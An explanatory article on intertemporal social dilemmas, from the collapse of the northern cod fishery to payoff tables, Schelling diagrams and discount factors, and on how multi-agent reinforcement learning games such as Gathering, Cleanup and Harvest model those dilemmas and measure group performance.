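# Intertemporal social dilemmas: when defection pays only in the short run

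## From one-shot dilemmas to dilemmas that unfold over time

In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all act selfishly. In an intertemporal social dilemma, the selfish choice benefits the person who makes it at first, and the harm to the group, which often includes that person, comes later. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied such dilemmas among people for decades, with fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems as the usual examples. More recently, computer scientists have built them into small video games to see how artificial agents that learn from reward behave when they share a resource.

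The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador are a well-documented case. Emery (1992), in *The Northern Cod Crisis*, a paper for the Canadian parliament, estimates that boats caught about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950, with no obvious decline in the stock. Bigger ships then began to trawl the deeper water where the cod gather to spawn. The catch peaked at 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and had fallen to 139,000 tonnes by 1978. The spawning stock fell from 1.6 million tonnes in the early 1960s to between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes in 1992. Canada closed the fishery that July, and nearly 30,000 people in Newfoundland and Labrador lost their jobs, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*. The stock did not re-enter what officials call the healthy zone until 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026).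 The new limit of 59,000 tonnes is less than a quarter of the old yearly catch, but Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, worries that even this endangers the stock in the long run.

A crew that held back in 1968 gave up income that year, and other crews could take the fish it had spared. States faced the same problem. After Canada claimed a 200-mile fishing zone in 1977, European fleets kept catching cod just outside it, despite a ban by the regional fisheries organisation. Short-term interests also encouraged overfishing when a single government made the decision. In 1989 federal scientists calculated that a catch of 125,000 tonnes would fit Canada's own conservation target, but the minister allowed 235,000, partly to "minimize job losses". Some of the overfishing was an honest mistake rather than the result of bad incentives, because, as Emery also records, scientists in the 1980s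 had overestimated how fast the stock was growing.

### The one-shot dilemma

The simplest model of such a conflict has no time in it at all. Two players each choose once, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs describe everything that can happen. R is the reward each gets if both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

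- R > P: both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.
- R > S: a player would sooner cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats an arrangement in which the players take turns exploiting each other.
- T > R, or P > S, or both: there is some reason to defect.

Suppose two fishing crews share a bay. If both hold back, each earns 3, and if both overfish, each earns 1. If only one overfishes, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing earns a crew 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other overfishes. Each crew therefore does better by overfishing whatever the other does, so both overfish and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3.

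The last condition in the list contains two separate motives to defect. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R. Fear is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector, P − S. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses these words only for the payoff differences, not for what anyone feels. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. Two other classic games have only one each, as shown by the payoffs Leibo and colleagues use for them.

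| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In chicken, the best reply to a defector is to give way, so greed is the only reason to defect. In the stag hunt, nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, and a player defects only out of doubt that the other will cooperate. Some writers would not call these two games social dilemmas. The psychologist Robyn Dawes's formal definition, from 1980, requires that defection give a player the best outcome whatever the others do, and only the prisoner's dilemma meets that condition among the three games. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, argue for a broader definition that includes all three. They also object that Dawes's definition ignores time,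 even though the consequences for the individual are often immediate while those for the group build up slowly.

### What a single choice leaves out

Leibo and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, make a similar complaint about the payoff table and take it further by pointing out that real dilemmas unfold over time. A fishing crew makes thousands of small decisions about where to go, how long to leave the nets down and when to turn back, none of which is simply "defect". A haul that shows restraint when fish are plentiful may be ruinous when they are scarce. Cooperation and defection therefore describe whole policies, the rules by which a player picks its actions. They also come in degrees, since a crew can exceed a sustainable catch by 5 per cent or by 50.

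The table also assumes that the players choose at the same time and know the payoffs. In practice, crews can watch each other leave harbour and adjust. They also cannot be sure of the payoffs, because they cannot count the fish, and for most of the 1980s the government's scientists could not count them reliably either.

To put these features back, Leibo and colleagues built a game called Gathering. Two players collect apples, worth 1 each, which reappear some time after a player eats them. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits take the rival out of the game for a while. Hits earn no reward, so the only benefit of firing is time alone with the apples. The researchers treat aggressive policies as defecting and measure aggression by how often a player fires. Because that frequency varies continuously, they use two cut-off points. Policies below the lower one count as cooperating, policies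 above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

The researchers then built a payoff table from the trained agents' behavior. They took peaceful policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and brief removals after a hit, and aggressive policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. They played these policies against each other for whole episodes and entered the average earnings as R, P, S and T. When the result was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. A second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught, also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with some cases of chicken and stag hunt.

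Although the two games can look identical on paper, agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The researchers attribute this to larger networks being better at learning difficult skills. In Gathering, the difficult skill is hitting a moving rival, while picking apples in peace is easy. In Wolfpack, it is hunting together. The researchers compared only two sizes of network, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size in general. But it does show that two dilemmas with the same kind of payoff table can lead learners in opposite directions, because the table doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn.

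### Games with a changing state

Gathering is modeled as a Markov game. At every step the game is in some state, which for a fishery would include where the boats are and how many fish remain. All players act, and their joint actions, sometimes together with chance, determine each player's reward and the next state. The one-shot dilemma is the special case with a single state. Playing a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times still involves only one state, since the payoff table is the same in every round whatever the players did before. In a fishery, however, today's catch changes what anyone can earn tomorrow.

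A player need not see the full state. In Gathering each agent sees a window of 16 by 21 squares around its own position, and its policy maps what is in that window to an action, or to probabilities over actions. What the agent tries to maximise is its return, the sum of its rewards over an episode. Usually later rewards count for less in that sum:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. A player with γ = 0 cares only about the present step, while a player with γ = 1 weighs every step equally.

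Small differences in γ greatly change how far ahead an agent looks. An agent that earns 1 at every step for ever has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ). This number, the effective horizon, roughly measures how many steps ahead still matter to the agent. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 by default, in episodes of 1,000 steps. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1 per cent. If overuse early in an episode ruins the second half, an agent with this discount factor gives that loss almost no weight when it decides how much to use.

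In Gathering and Wolfpack, more patient agents (those with a higher γ) defected more readily, contrary to what one might expect from the above. For Gathering, the likely reason is that aggression takes time now and brings rewards only later, once the rival is gone, so a short-sighted agent has little use for it. Patience favours whichever policy has the later payoff, so it can favour restraint only where defection brings gains first and losses later, as with the cod.

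The agents in these experiments are independent learners. Each learns by trial and error from its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment, without reasoning about what they want or how they will respond to what it learns. Because the other agents are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing. Leibo and colleagues accept this drawback deliberately, because they want to know what groups of such learners end up doing rather than what an ideally rational player should do.

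### Taking less and giving more

The cod fishery is a commons dilemma, in which people share a resource and cooperate by taking less of it. In a public goods dilemma, people cooperate by giving up something of their own to provide something everyone can use. Van Lange and colleagues call the two kinds "take some" and "give some" dilemmas. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) mentions everyday cases of both. Sharing a local fishery is a commons dilemma, while repairing an irrigation system every year and keeping a common food store for the winter are public goods dilemmas.

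Their own public goods example is a game called Cleanup. Five players collect apples worth 1 each in an orchard some distance from a river. Waste keeps building up in the river, which slows the apples' growth and stops it once waste covers 40 per cent of the water. Every episode begins at roughly that point. Players can clear the waste with a cleaning beam. They can also fine one another, which takes 1 from the player who imposes the fine and 50 from the player who receives it.

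In Cleanup, cleaning the river earns nothing directly and takes time away from picking apples. A player does best by staying in the orchard as long as somebody else cleans, but if all five players stay there, nobody earns anything. The commons counterpart is Harvest, a game in which apples regrow only near other apples, so heavy picking can strip a patch permanently. Defecting in Harvest brings an immediate benefit and later damage, while cooperating in Cleanup means giving up apples now so that more can grow later.

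Psychologists had drawn much the same distinction decades earlier. John Platt's *Social Traps* (1973) described situations that, like a fish trap, are easy to enter and hard to leave. In a trap, an act brings a quick reward but a bad long-run consequence. In what Platt called a countertrap or fence, a quick penalty deters people from an act that would be beneficial in the long run. In one example of a fence, which Platt took from the economist Thomas Schelling, a mattress falls from a car onto a busy holiday road. Traffic backs up for miles, but no driver stops to move the mattress, because those far behind do not know about it and those who have just passed it no longer have a reason to care.

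Platt drew on the behavioural psychology of B. F. Skinner, which led to an explanation of why delay does so much harm. When a reward follows within seconds, it is clear which act earned it, but a consequence that arrives much later could be due to any of thousands of earlier acts. Researchers who train artificial agents call this the problem of temporal credit assignment. The first remedy Platt listed was therefore to bring the late consequence forward, so that people feel it when they act. Another was to set up an authority that issues licences and limits the catch, but catch limits can fail. Canada's cod fishery had official limits from 1973, but according to Emery they did not restrain any fleet in their first years, and later limits were based on estimates that were too optimistic.

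A trap can also catch one person acting alone. Platt's examples include smoking and overeating, where the same person gets the pleasure first and suffers the harm later. Sattler (1988), in *Solving Social Dilemmas*, describes a 1983 experiment in which the psychologists David Messick and Carol McClelland tried to separate this temporal trap from the social one. They asked 56 students to draw as many points as they could from a pool without emptying it. The pool partly refilled after every round. Students who had a pool to themselves made it last longer than those who shared one in groups of three or six. Everyone faced the temporal trap, so the comparison shows how much worse things get when other people are added, but not how a group would do if the consequences of taking too much were immediate.

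Hughes and colleagues identify collective action and temporal credit assignment as two obstacles for learning agents. An agent may strip an orchard bare because its neighbours would have eaten whatever it left. It may also have failed to connect the bare ground with its own picking hundreds of steps earlier, or have discounted the loss to almost nothing. Running one agent alone in the orchard helps to tell these explanations apart, because an agent that still picks it clean cannot be responding to rivals.

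## What makes a sequential dilemma intertemporal

With two players, four payoffs determine whether a game is a social dilemma. Five players who can each cooperate or defect produce 32 combinations of choices, each with five payoffs, which is too many to grasp at once. Hughes and colleagues therefore use a simpler Schelling diagram, named after Thomas Schelling. It works when the players are interchangeable, so that a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many of the others cooperate.

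### Reading a Schelling diagram

Suppose five fishing crews share a bay for an eighteen-week season. The invented figures below are one crew's earnings over the whole season.

| Number of other crews that hold back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings of a crew that holds back | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Earnings of a crew that overfishes | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

A Schelling diagram plots the two rows of earnings as lines, with the number of other cooperators along the bottom. Each column shows the choice one crew faces, given what the other four do. If three of them hold back, the crew earns 14 by holding back too and 20 by overfishing. When all five cooperate, each earns 18, which is the right-hand end of the cooperators' line. When all five defect, each earns 5, which is the left-hand end of the defectors' line.

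In this bay the defectors' line is higher everywhere, so a crew does better by overfishing, whatever the others do. All five crews overfishing is the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. But both lines rise to the right, because every crew benefits when the others hold back. If four crews hold back and the fifth joins them, the fifth gives up 7, but each of the other four gains 4.

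The diagram also shows the minimum viable coalition size, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines as the smallest number of cooperators who each earn more than a defector earns when everyone defects. In the bay that number is two, since two crews that hold back earn 6 each instead of 5. Such a pair is not stable, because either crew could earn 10 by going back to overfishing.

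### The definition for any number of players

Hughes and colleagues start from a Markov game and two sets of policies that do not overlap. Policies in one set count as cooperating and policies in the other as defecting. Let R_c(ℓ) be the average return of a cooperator when ℓ of the other players cooperate, and R_d(ℓ) the average return of a defector in the same situation. A game with N players is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

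- R_c(N−1) > R_d(0): players earn more when all cooperate than when all defect. In the bay, 18 is more than 5.
- R_c(N−1) > R_c(0): a cooperator earns more among cooperators than among defectors. In the bay, 18 is more than 2.
- R_d(ℓ) > R_c(ℓ) when few others cooperate (fear), when many others cooperate (greed), or in both cases. The bay has both, since 5 is more than 2 and 25 is more than 18.

The original notation is slightly inconsistent because the number of cooperators sometimes includes the player whose payoff is being considered and sometimes doesn't. As a result, one condition, read literally, refers to the payoff of a cooperator in a group with no cooperators. Counting only the other cooperators throughout fixes this and matches the original diagrams.

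The two lines can also cross. Suppose a crew that overfishes earned 5, 7, 9, 11 or 13 as the number of other crews holding back rose from zero to four, while cooperators earned the same as before. A crew would then earn more by overfishing if at most one other crew held back, and more by holding back if two or more did. This is a five-player stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which everyone overfishes and another in which everyone holds back. Fear is the only motive to defect. If the lines cross the other way, and overfishing earns more only when most others hold back, the game resembles chicken, and in equilibrium some crews hold back while others overfish.

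The two-player definition from Leibo and colleagues required steady cooperation to yield more than taking turns exploiting each other. The N-player conditions include no such requirement. If the temptation payoff in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma rises from 4 to 7, two players who take turns average 3.5 a round, against 3 for steady cooperation, but the game still meets all three N-player conditions.

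*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du et al., 2025) closes this gap by requiring the group's total return to rise whenever one player switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others do. The bay meets this condition because its total return rises with each cooperator, from 25 with none to 42, 57, 70, 81 and finally 90 with five. The paper's condition on temptation is more lenient, because defection must give a player a higher return than cooperation against only one combination of the others' policies, which can be anywhere on the diagram.

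### Best in the short run

A sequential social dilemma is intertemporal if defecting is always the best policy in the short run. More precisely, for any starting state and any policies of the other players, the policy with the highest return over the next k steps must be a defecting one for every sufficiently small k.

Suppose that in the first week, a crew in the bay earns 1 by holding back and 2 by overfishing. The other crews' choices make no difference yet, because nobody has had time to thin out the fish. The Schelling diagram for that week has two flat lines with the defectors' line on top, as in Hughes and colleagues' sketch of the short run. If all five crews hold back, each keeps earning 1 a week and finishes with 18. If all five overfish, each earns 2 in each of the first two weeks, 1 in the third and nothing after that, for a total of 5.

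There is no dilemma in the first week, because five crews that all overfish each earn twice what they would if they all held back. Individual and group interests conflict only over a period long enough for overfishing to reduce the catch.

### Retaliation and depletion

Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma also have a reason to look ahead, but for them the later loss comes from the other player's response. In the previous section, the payoffs were 3 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, and 4 and 0 when only one defects. If the other player uses grim trigger, a policy that cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for ever, defecting gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore better for anyone with a discount factor above 1/3. If the other player always cooperates, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 in every round, and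 even a perfectly patient player has no selfish reason to stop.

Overfishing reduces the fish stock whether or not anyone retaliates. Even if the other four crews keep holding back, a crew that overfishes leaves fewer fish for itself next month, though that loss may be too small to deter it, as in the first version of the bay.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen et al., 2026) analyses the two kinds of loss with nearly the same game. Two learning agents each decide whether to give up c so that the other gains a larger amount b. In the repeated version, each agent sees what both did in the previous round. One policy that can sustain cooperation is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise. If both agents use it and one defects once, that agent saves c, but both defect in the next round and it misses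 out on b − c. After discounting by one round, the loss outweighs the saving when γ > c/(b − c). Unconditional cooperation by both agents cannot last, because either could stop giving up c and lose nothing.

In the other version, the benefit depends on the state of the environment. It is b_A when the environment is productive and a smaller b_B when it is degraded. Any defection leaves the environment degraded at the next step, while joint cooperation keeps it productive or restores it. Suppose an agent defects once against a partner who always cooperates. It saves c now but receives b_B instead of b_A at the next step, so defecting lowers its discounted return when γ > c/(b_A−b_B). With c = 1, b_A = 4 and b_B = 2, the threshold is 0.5. When γ is above the threshold, always cooperating is a stable outcome of learning, which it never is in the repeated game.

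In simulations, agents that began by defecting learned to cooperate in both states. But always defecting is also an equilibrium of this game, and the agents left it only because learning from small samples made their estimates fluctuate. Sufficient patience therefore makes cooperation possible here but doesn't guarantee it. The environment also recovers after a single step of joint cooperation, far more easily than a cod stock or an orchard where a bare patch stays bare.

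The distinction between retaliation and depletion is not always sharp. A modeller can treat the players' memory of earlier moves as a kind of state, and Geng and colleagues find a formal match between grim trigger and a policy that cooperates only while the environment is productive. Dilemmas also often involve both. In Harvest, players can fine someone who picks too many apples, and overpicking also stops the apples from regrowing.

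The repeated prisoner's dilemma also meets the formal condition for an intertemporal dilemma at k = 1, because defecting is best over the next single round whatever the other player does. The games are easier to tell apart by when joint defection starts to hurt the players. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two defectors earn 1 each instead of 3 from the first round. In the bay, five defectors are better off than five cooperators until the fish run low.

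Patience tends to favour cooperation in either game, provided that present choices have later consequences. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes language-model agents that play a repeated giving game and learn about each other through gossip. Stinginess hurts an agent only because others hear of it and retaliate. Across discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose, especially those designed for step-by-step reasoning.

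### Gathering, where defection pays late

In Gathering, patience had the opposite effect. Agents there use the beam to gain time alone with scarce apples, and that benefit comes only later (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*).

Each agent had its own neural network, which estimated the return from each of eight actions, such as stepping forward, turning or firing the beam. The agents acted at random at first and relied increasingly on these estimates as training went on. To test the effect of patience, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with different discount factors at different levels of apple scarcity and measured how often they fired while both were in the game. The more patient agents fired more, except when apples were very plentiful. Apples then came back faster than one agent could pick them, so removing the rival gained nothing, and even the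 patient agents rarely fired.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two peaceful agents each pick half an apple per step. An agent that attacks spends ten steps aiming and picks nothing, then has the orchard to itself for 25 steps and picks one apple per step. Over the 35 steps, the attacker collects 25 apples and a peaceful agent collects 17.5. Attacking is better with γ = 0.99, when the discounted totals are about 20.1 for attacking and 14.8 for peace, but worse with γ = 0.9, when they are about 3.2 and 4.9.

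The attacker earns nothing over the first ten steps, and a player who considers only those steps does best by picking apples without attacking. Gathering with these numbers is therefore not an intertemporal dilemma, although it can be a sequential one.

A high discount factor therefore does not indicate a cooperative disposition. Raising γ encourages attacks in Gathering but makes restraint more attractive in Harvest, where the later reward comes from leaving apples on the ground.

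Wolfpack fits this explanation less well, because more patient agents hunted alone more often. Hunting together also takes time, since the wolves have to find each other before they set off, or one has to find the prey and wait for its partner. If only delay mattered, we would expect patience to favour the joint hunt. Leibo and colleagues offer the delay explanation only for Gathering.

The discount factor may also affect how well the agents learn, since it changes what their networks have to predict. Other training details did matter. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less in both games, even though the payoffs were the same. The researchers suggest that in Gathering, extra experience helps an agent dodge the beam more than aim it. The delay explanation for Gathering is plausible, but Wolfpack is a reason not to treat the experiment as a clean test of it.

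### Where the definition is loose

Whether a game counts as a dilemma depends partly on which policies the analyst puts in each set. Hughes and colleagues produced cooperators for Harvest by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. They produced free-riders for Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the other agents a small reward for the group's success to encourage them to clean. These choices are sensible, and both games turned out to be social dilemmas under them. But the resulting diagrams compare particular ways of cooperating and defecting, so a stricter or looser limit on picking would have changed the cooperators' line in the Harvest diagram.

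The labels also fit awkwardly with the short-run condition, because they apply to whole policies while the condition concerns only the first k steps. A crew that overfishes for one week and then holds back for seventeen earns just as much in that week as a crew that overfishes all season. We can't use the definition to tell whether the first crew is a defector until someone decides how much overfishing counts as defection.

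Willis and colleagues rely more on learning to define cooperation. In their experiments, agents count as fully cooperative if their total return matches that of agents trained to maximise the group's total. This treats cooperation as a matter of degree and avoids designing a cooperative policy by hand. But it depends on training finding a good joint policy, which is hard in these games.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) replaces the two sets with the price of anarchy, which is the highest total return that any joint policy can achieve divided by the total return at the worst Nash equilibrium. If this ratio exceeds 1, the game is a social dilemma. This test is simpler, but it requires finding the equilibria, which is rarely possible in a game with so many states. The ratio also contains no information about timing, so it cannot distinguish intertemporal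 dilemmas from other social dilemmas.

All the definitions that use a Schelling diagram work poorly for unequal players, because the diagram shows only how many players cooperate, not which ones. If one of the five crews owns a trawler and the others have rowing boats, it matters a great deal which crews hold back. Du and colleagues note that the formal conditions cover only symmetrical games.

The starting state poses a further difficulty. Every episode of Cleanup begins with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so all policies earn nothing for the first few steps and free-riding has no advantage over cleaning. If nobody else cleans, free-riding continues to earn nothing, and a player who could clear enough waste alone would do better by cleaning first and picking apples afterwards. Whether one player can do this depends on the version. In a seven-player version, Willis and colleagues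 found that waste built up faster than a single agent could remove it, and they slowed the build-up for smaller groups. Once apples are growing, free-riding does have a short-run advantage, because a player who leaves for the river immediately gives up apples.

Harvest has a milder form of the same problem. A player three steps from the nearest apple earns nothing over the next step or two, whatever its policy. Allowing ties would not help, because Gathering would then also qualify whenever no apple is within reach. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) informally describes selfish acts as strictly better on short timescales. This is closer to the condition the definition needs, which is that defecting earns more over a period long enough for a player to reach some reward but too short for the damage to arrive.

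If R_c and R_d are discounted returns, the same bay can stop being a dilemma when the crews become impatient. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5 per week, a season in which everyone overfishes is worth 3.25 to each crew at the start, while a season in which everyone holds back is worth only about 2. All five crews would then prefer to overfish together, even though this ruins the bay, so by their own valuation each crew's interest would no longer conflict with the group's. An observer who cares about the whole season would still call the outcome a disaster.

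The word "intertemporal" also doesn't settle whether defection pays the individual in the long run. In the first version of the bay, a crew that weighs all eighteen weeks equally still earns more by overfishing, whatever the others do. In the stag hunt version, the same crew would hold back if it expected at least two others to do so. Both versions count as intertemporal, and their first weeks can be identical. The definition does exclude a bay in which overfishing always reduces a crew's total earnings for the season, because neither fear nor greed would then give the crew a reason to overfish. Crews there might still overfish out of short-sightedness, much as Platt's smokers harm themselves, but teaching them to look further ahead would be enough to stop them. It would not be enough in the first version of the bay, because most of the damage a crew does falls on the other four.

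## The Common Harvest game and how it is measured

In Common Harvest, several players share an orchard laid out on a square grid. Each apple is worth 1 to whoever picks it, and new apples grow only near other apples. Papers call its versions the commons game, Harvest, HarvestPatch or Commons Harvest. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced the first version for learning agents, the commons game, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*.

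### One step of play

At every step, each player sees part of the orchard and chooses an action. In the commons game, a player sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It can step in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. A player automatically picks any apple it walks onto, so to spare one it has to walk round it or wait.

Apples can then grow back. For each empty spot where an apple can grow, the program counts the apples within two squares and looks up the probability that a new one appears. The table gives these probabilities for the two early versions and for Commons Harvest in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021).

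| Apples within two squares | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons game (Perolat and colleagues) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Harvest (Hughes and colleagues) | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Commons Harvest (Melting Pot) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The papers measure distance differently, but on a square grid a radius of 2 covers the same twelve surrounding squares either way. The regrowth probabilities differ a great deal. With one apple nearby, a spot stays empty for an average of 100 steps in the commons game, 200 in Harvest and 1,000 in Commons Harvest. The probabilities can differ even between maps with the same name. meltingpot-pz's *Commons Harvest*, the documentation for a later port of the game, lists a probability of 0.0025 instead of 0.001 for one neighbouring apple on the open map.

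In this example, five growing spots form a cross, with no other apples in range. Every spot is within two squares of every other, so each empty spot has all the remaining apples as neighbours. Under the Harvest probabilities, the expected number of new apples per step is as follows.

| Apples left on the cross | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected new apples per step | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

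The cross produces apples fastest when it holds three, with a new one appearing about every ten steps. When only one apple is left, the next takes about 50 steps to appear. When none are left, nothing grows until the episode ends and the orchard resets. Fish stocks behave similarly, since a half-full sea can produce more new fish than a full or nearly empty one.

Apples can grow back on a bare spot if others survive within two squares of it, so the orchard can regrow inwards from the edge. If there are no apples within that range, the spot stays bare.

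### From human players to learning agents

The game descends from computer experiments with people. Janssen and Ostrom (2008), in *TURFS in the lab*, had participants harvest a renewable resource in real time, with sessions in which they could talk and agree on informal rules. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, used a similar environment to test whether people would pay to replace open access with private property. CoMSES's *Token Foraging in a Commons Dilemma*, a computer model of such experiments, has four agents collect tokens on a 28-by-28 grid for four simulated minutes. The tokens renew at a rate that depends on their density.

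Perolat and colleagues kept the shared space and the density rule but replaced the people with independent learners, which cannot talk or bargain. They also changed the punishment. In one of the earlier experiments, participants could pay a fee to fine one another. The commons game instead uses a beam, as Gathering does, and a single hit removes a rival from play for 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues consider removal more realistic than a fine because it has an effect inside the game and not only on the scores.

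### What the variations change

Hughes and colleagues went back to fines in Harvest, at the same rates as in Cleanup (1 for the sender, 50 for the target). A time-out temporarily reduces the number of pickers, so the apples can recover even if nobody has learned restraint. A fine leaves every picker in place, so it protects the apples only if players change their behaviour to avoid it. The fine is also the harsher penalty, because a player can pick at most one apple per step and so misses at most 25 apples during a 25-step time-out.

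The number of players varies too. Perolat and colleagues used twelve in their main experiments, Hughes and colleagues used five, and Melting Pot uses seven. Perolat and colleagues designed one large map so that a single agent could not strip it of apples but several easily could. Results from that map therefore depend on the number of players as well as on how selfish they are.

Most versions last 1,000 steps. In the final steps, players have no reason to spare an apple, because it will not have time to produce others. The meltingpot-pz port ends episodes at random, so its players cannot tell which step will be the last. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses episodes of 250 steps, with twelve players who each lose 0.01 per step. It keeps the fast regrowth of the original commons game. At Melting Pot's rates, an eaten apple with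 one neighbour would usually not regrow within 250 steps.

Walls determine whether players can keep each other out. Perolat and colleagues compared three maps with identical apples and four regions. Each region had one entrance on one map, three entrances on another and no walls on the third. A player can use a time-out beam to defend a region with a single entrance, and rewards were less equal on maps where regions were easier to defend.

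Melting Pot developed the idea into three maps, and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt them to run much faster on graphics processors. The open map has walls only around the outside. The closed map has two rooms, each with several apple patches and one entrance. A player that controls one of these rooms alone bears the whole loss from over-picking there, which gives a selfish player a reason for restraint that is missing on the open map. On the partnership map, each room has two entrances, so it takes two players to defend it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) presents this map as a test of whether agents can trust a partner both to guard the territory and to pick sustainably.

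Regrowth also depends on how the apples are arranged. In Harvest, some regions are only loosely connected, and picking an apple that links two of them can slow regrowth in both. HarvestPatch avoids this by using a regrowth radius of 3 and laying out its patches so that each apple is in range of all the others in its patch and none elsewhere. This makes it easy to identify the last apple in a patch, which *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* calls "endangered". A group that never eats endangered apples can harvest indefinitely, but this is minimal restraint, since a lone apple on the cross above produced only a fifth as much growth as three apples.

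### Four measures of a group's performance

One player's score is a poor measure of how the group is doing, because a low score might mean that the orchard is bare, that a rival keeps the player out, or that the player is choosing to wait. Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures instead, and later papers have largely adopted them. Below, N is the number of players, T is the number of steps, and Rᵢ is the undiscounted return of player i.

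Collective return, also called efficiency, is the total reward of the group:

U = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N

Papers scale this number differently. Perolat and colleagues describe it as an average over players, but their formula divides the total by the number of steps. Hughes and colleagues repeat both the description and the formula, while Altmann and colleagues use the plain total given here.

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

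E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The double sum adds up the differences in return between all pairs of players, counting each pair twice. E is 1 when all players earn the same and 1/N when one player earns everything, so the lowest possible score for five players is 0.2. The formula assumes that no player's return is negative, but fines can make returns negative.

Sustainability is the average time at which players collect their apples:

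S = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

Here tᵢ is the mean of the steps at which player i received a positive reward. It is about 500 when players pick steadily throughout a 1,000-step episode, and much lower when the group strips the orchard early.

Peace is the average number of players who are in the game rather than timed out:

P = (NT − total steps that players spend timed out) / T

If two players play for ten steps and one of them spends five steps timed out, P is (20 − 5)/10 = 1.5. The maximum is N, the number of players. P has no use in versions with fines because nobody leaves the game.

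Two invented episodes show how the first three measures work. Each lasts ten steps and starts with two players and six apples. The apples regrow faster than in any real version of the game, to keep the sums short. In the greedy episode, Ann picks at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 and Ben at steps 1 and 2, which leaves the orchard bare. In the restrained episode, Ann picks at steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and Ben at steps 2, 5, 8 and 10.

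| Episode | Ann's apples | Ben's apples | Collective return | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| Restrained | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.94 | 5.6 |

To calculate equality in the greedy episode, the difference of 2 between the players is counted twice, which makes 4. Dividing by 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 and subtracting from 1 gives 0.83. Ann's average picking time is 2.5 and Ben's is 1.5, so sustainability is their mean, 2.0. In the restrained episode, the average picking times are 5 and 6.25.

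Restraint scores higher on all three measures here, but an episode can also score high on some and low on another. If Ann and Ben both waited, then each picked one apple at step 9 and one at step 10, equality would be a perfect 1 and sustainability 9.5, but the collective return would be only 4, lower than in the greedy episode. Sustainability measures when players pick, which is an indirect sign of the orchard's health. It also gives each player equal weight, so someone who picks a single late apple affects the score as much as someone who picks fifty.

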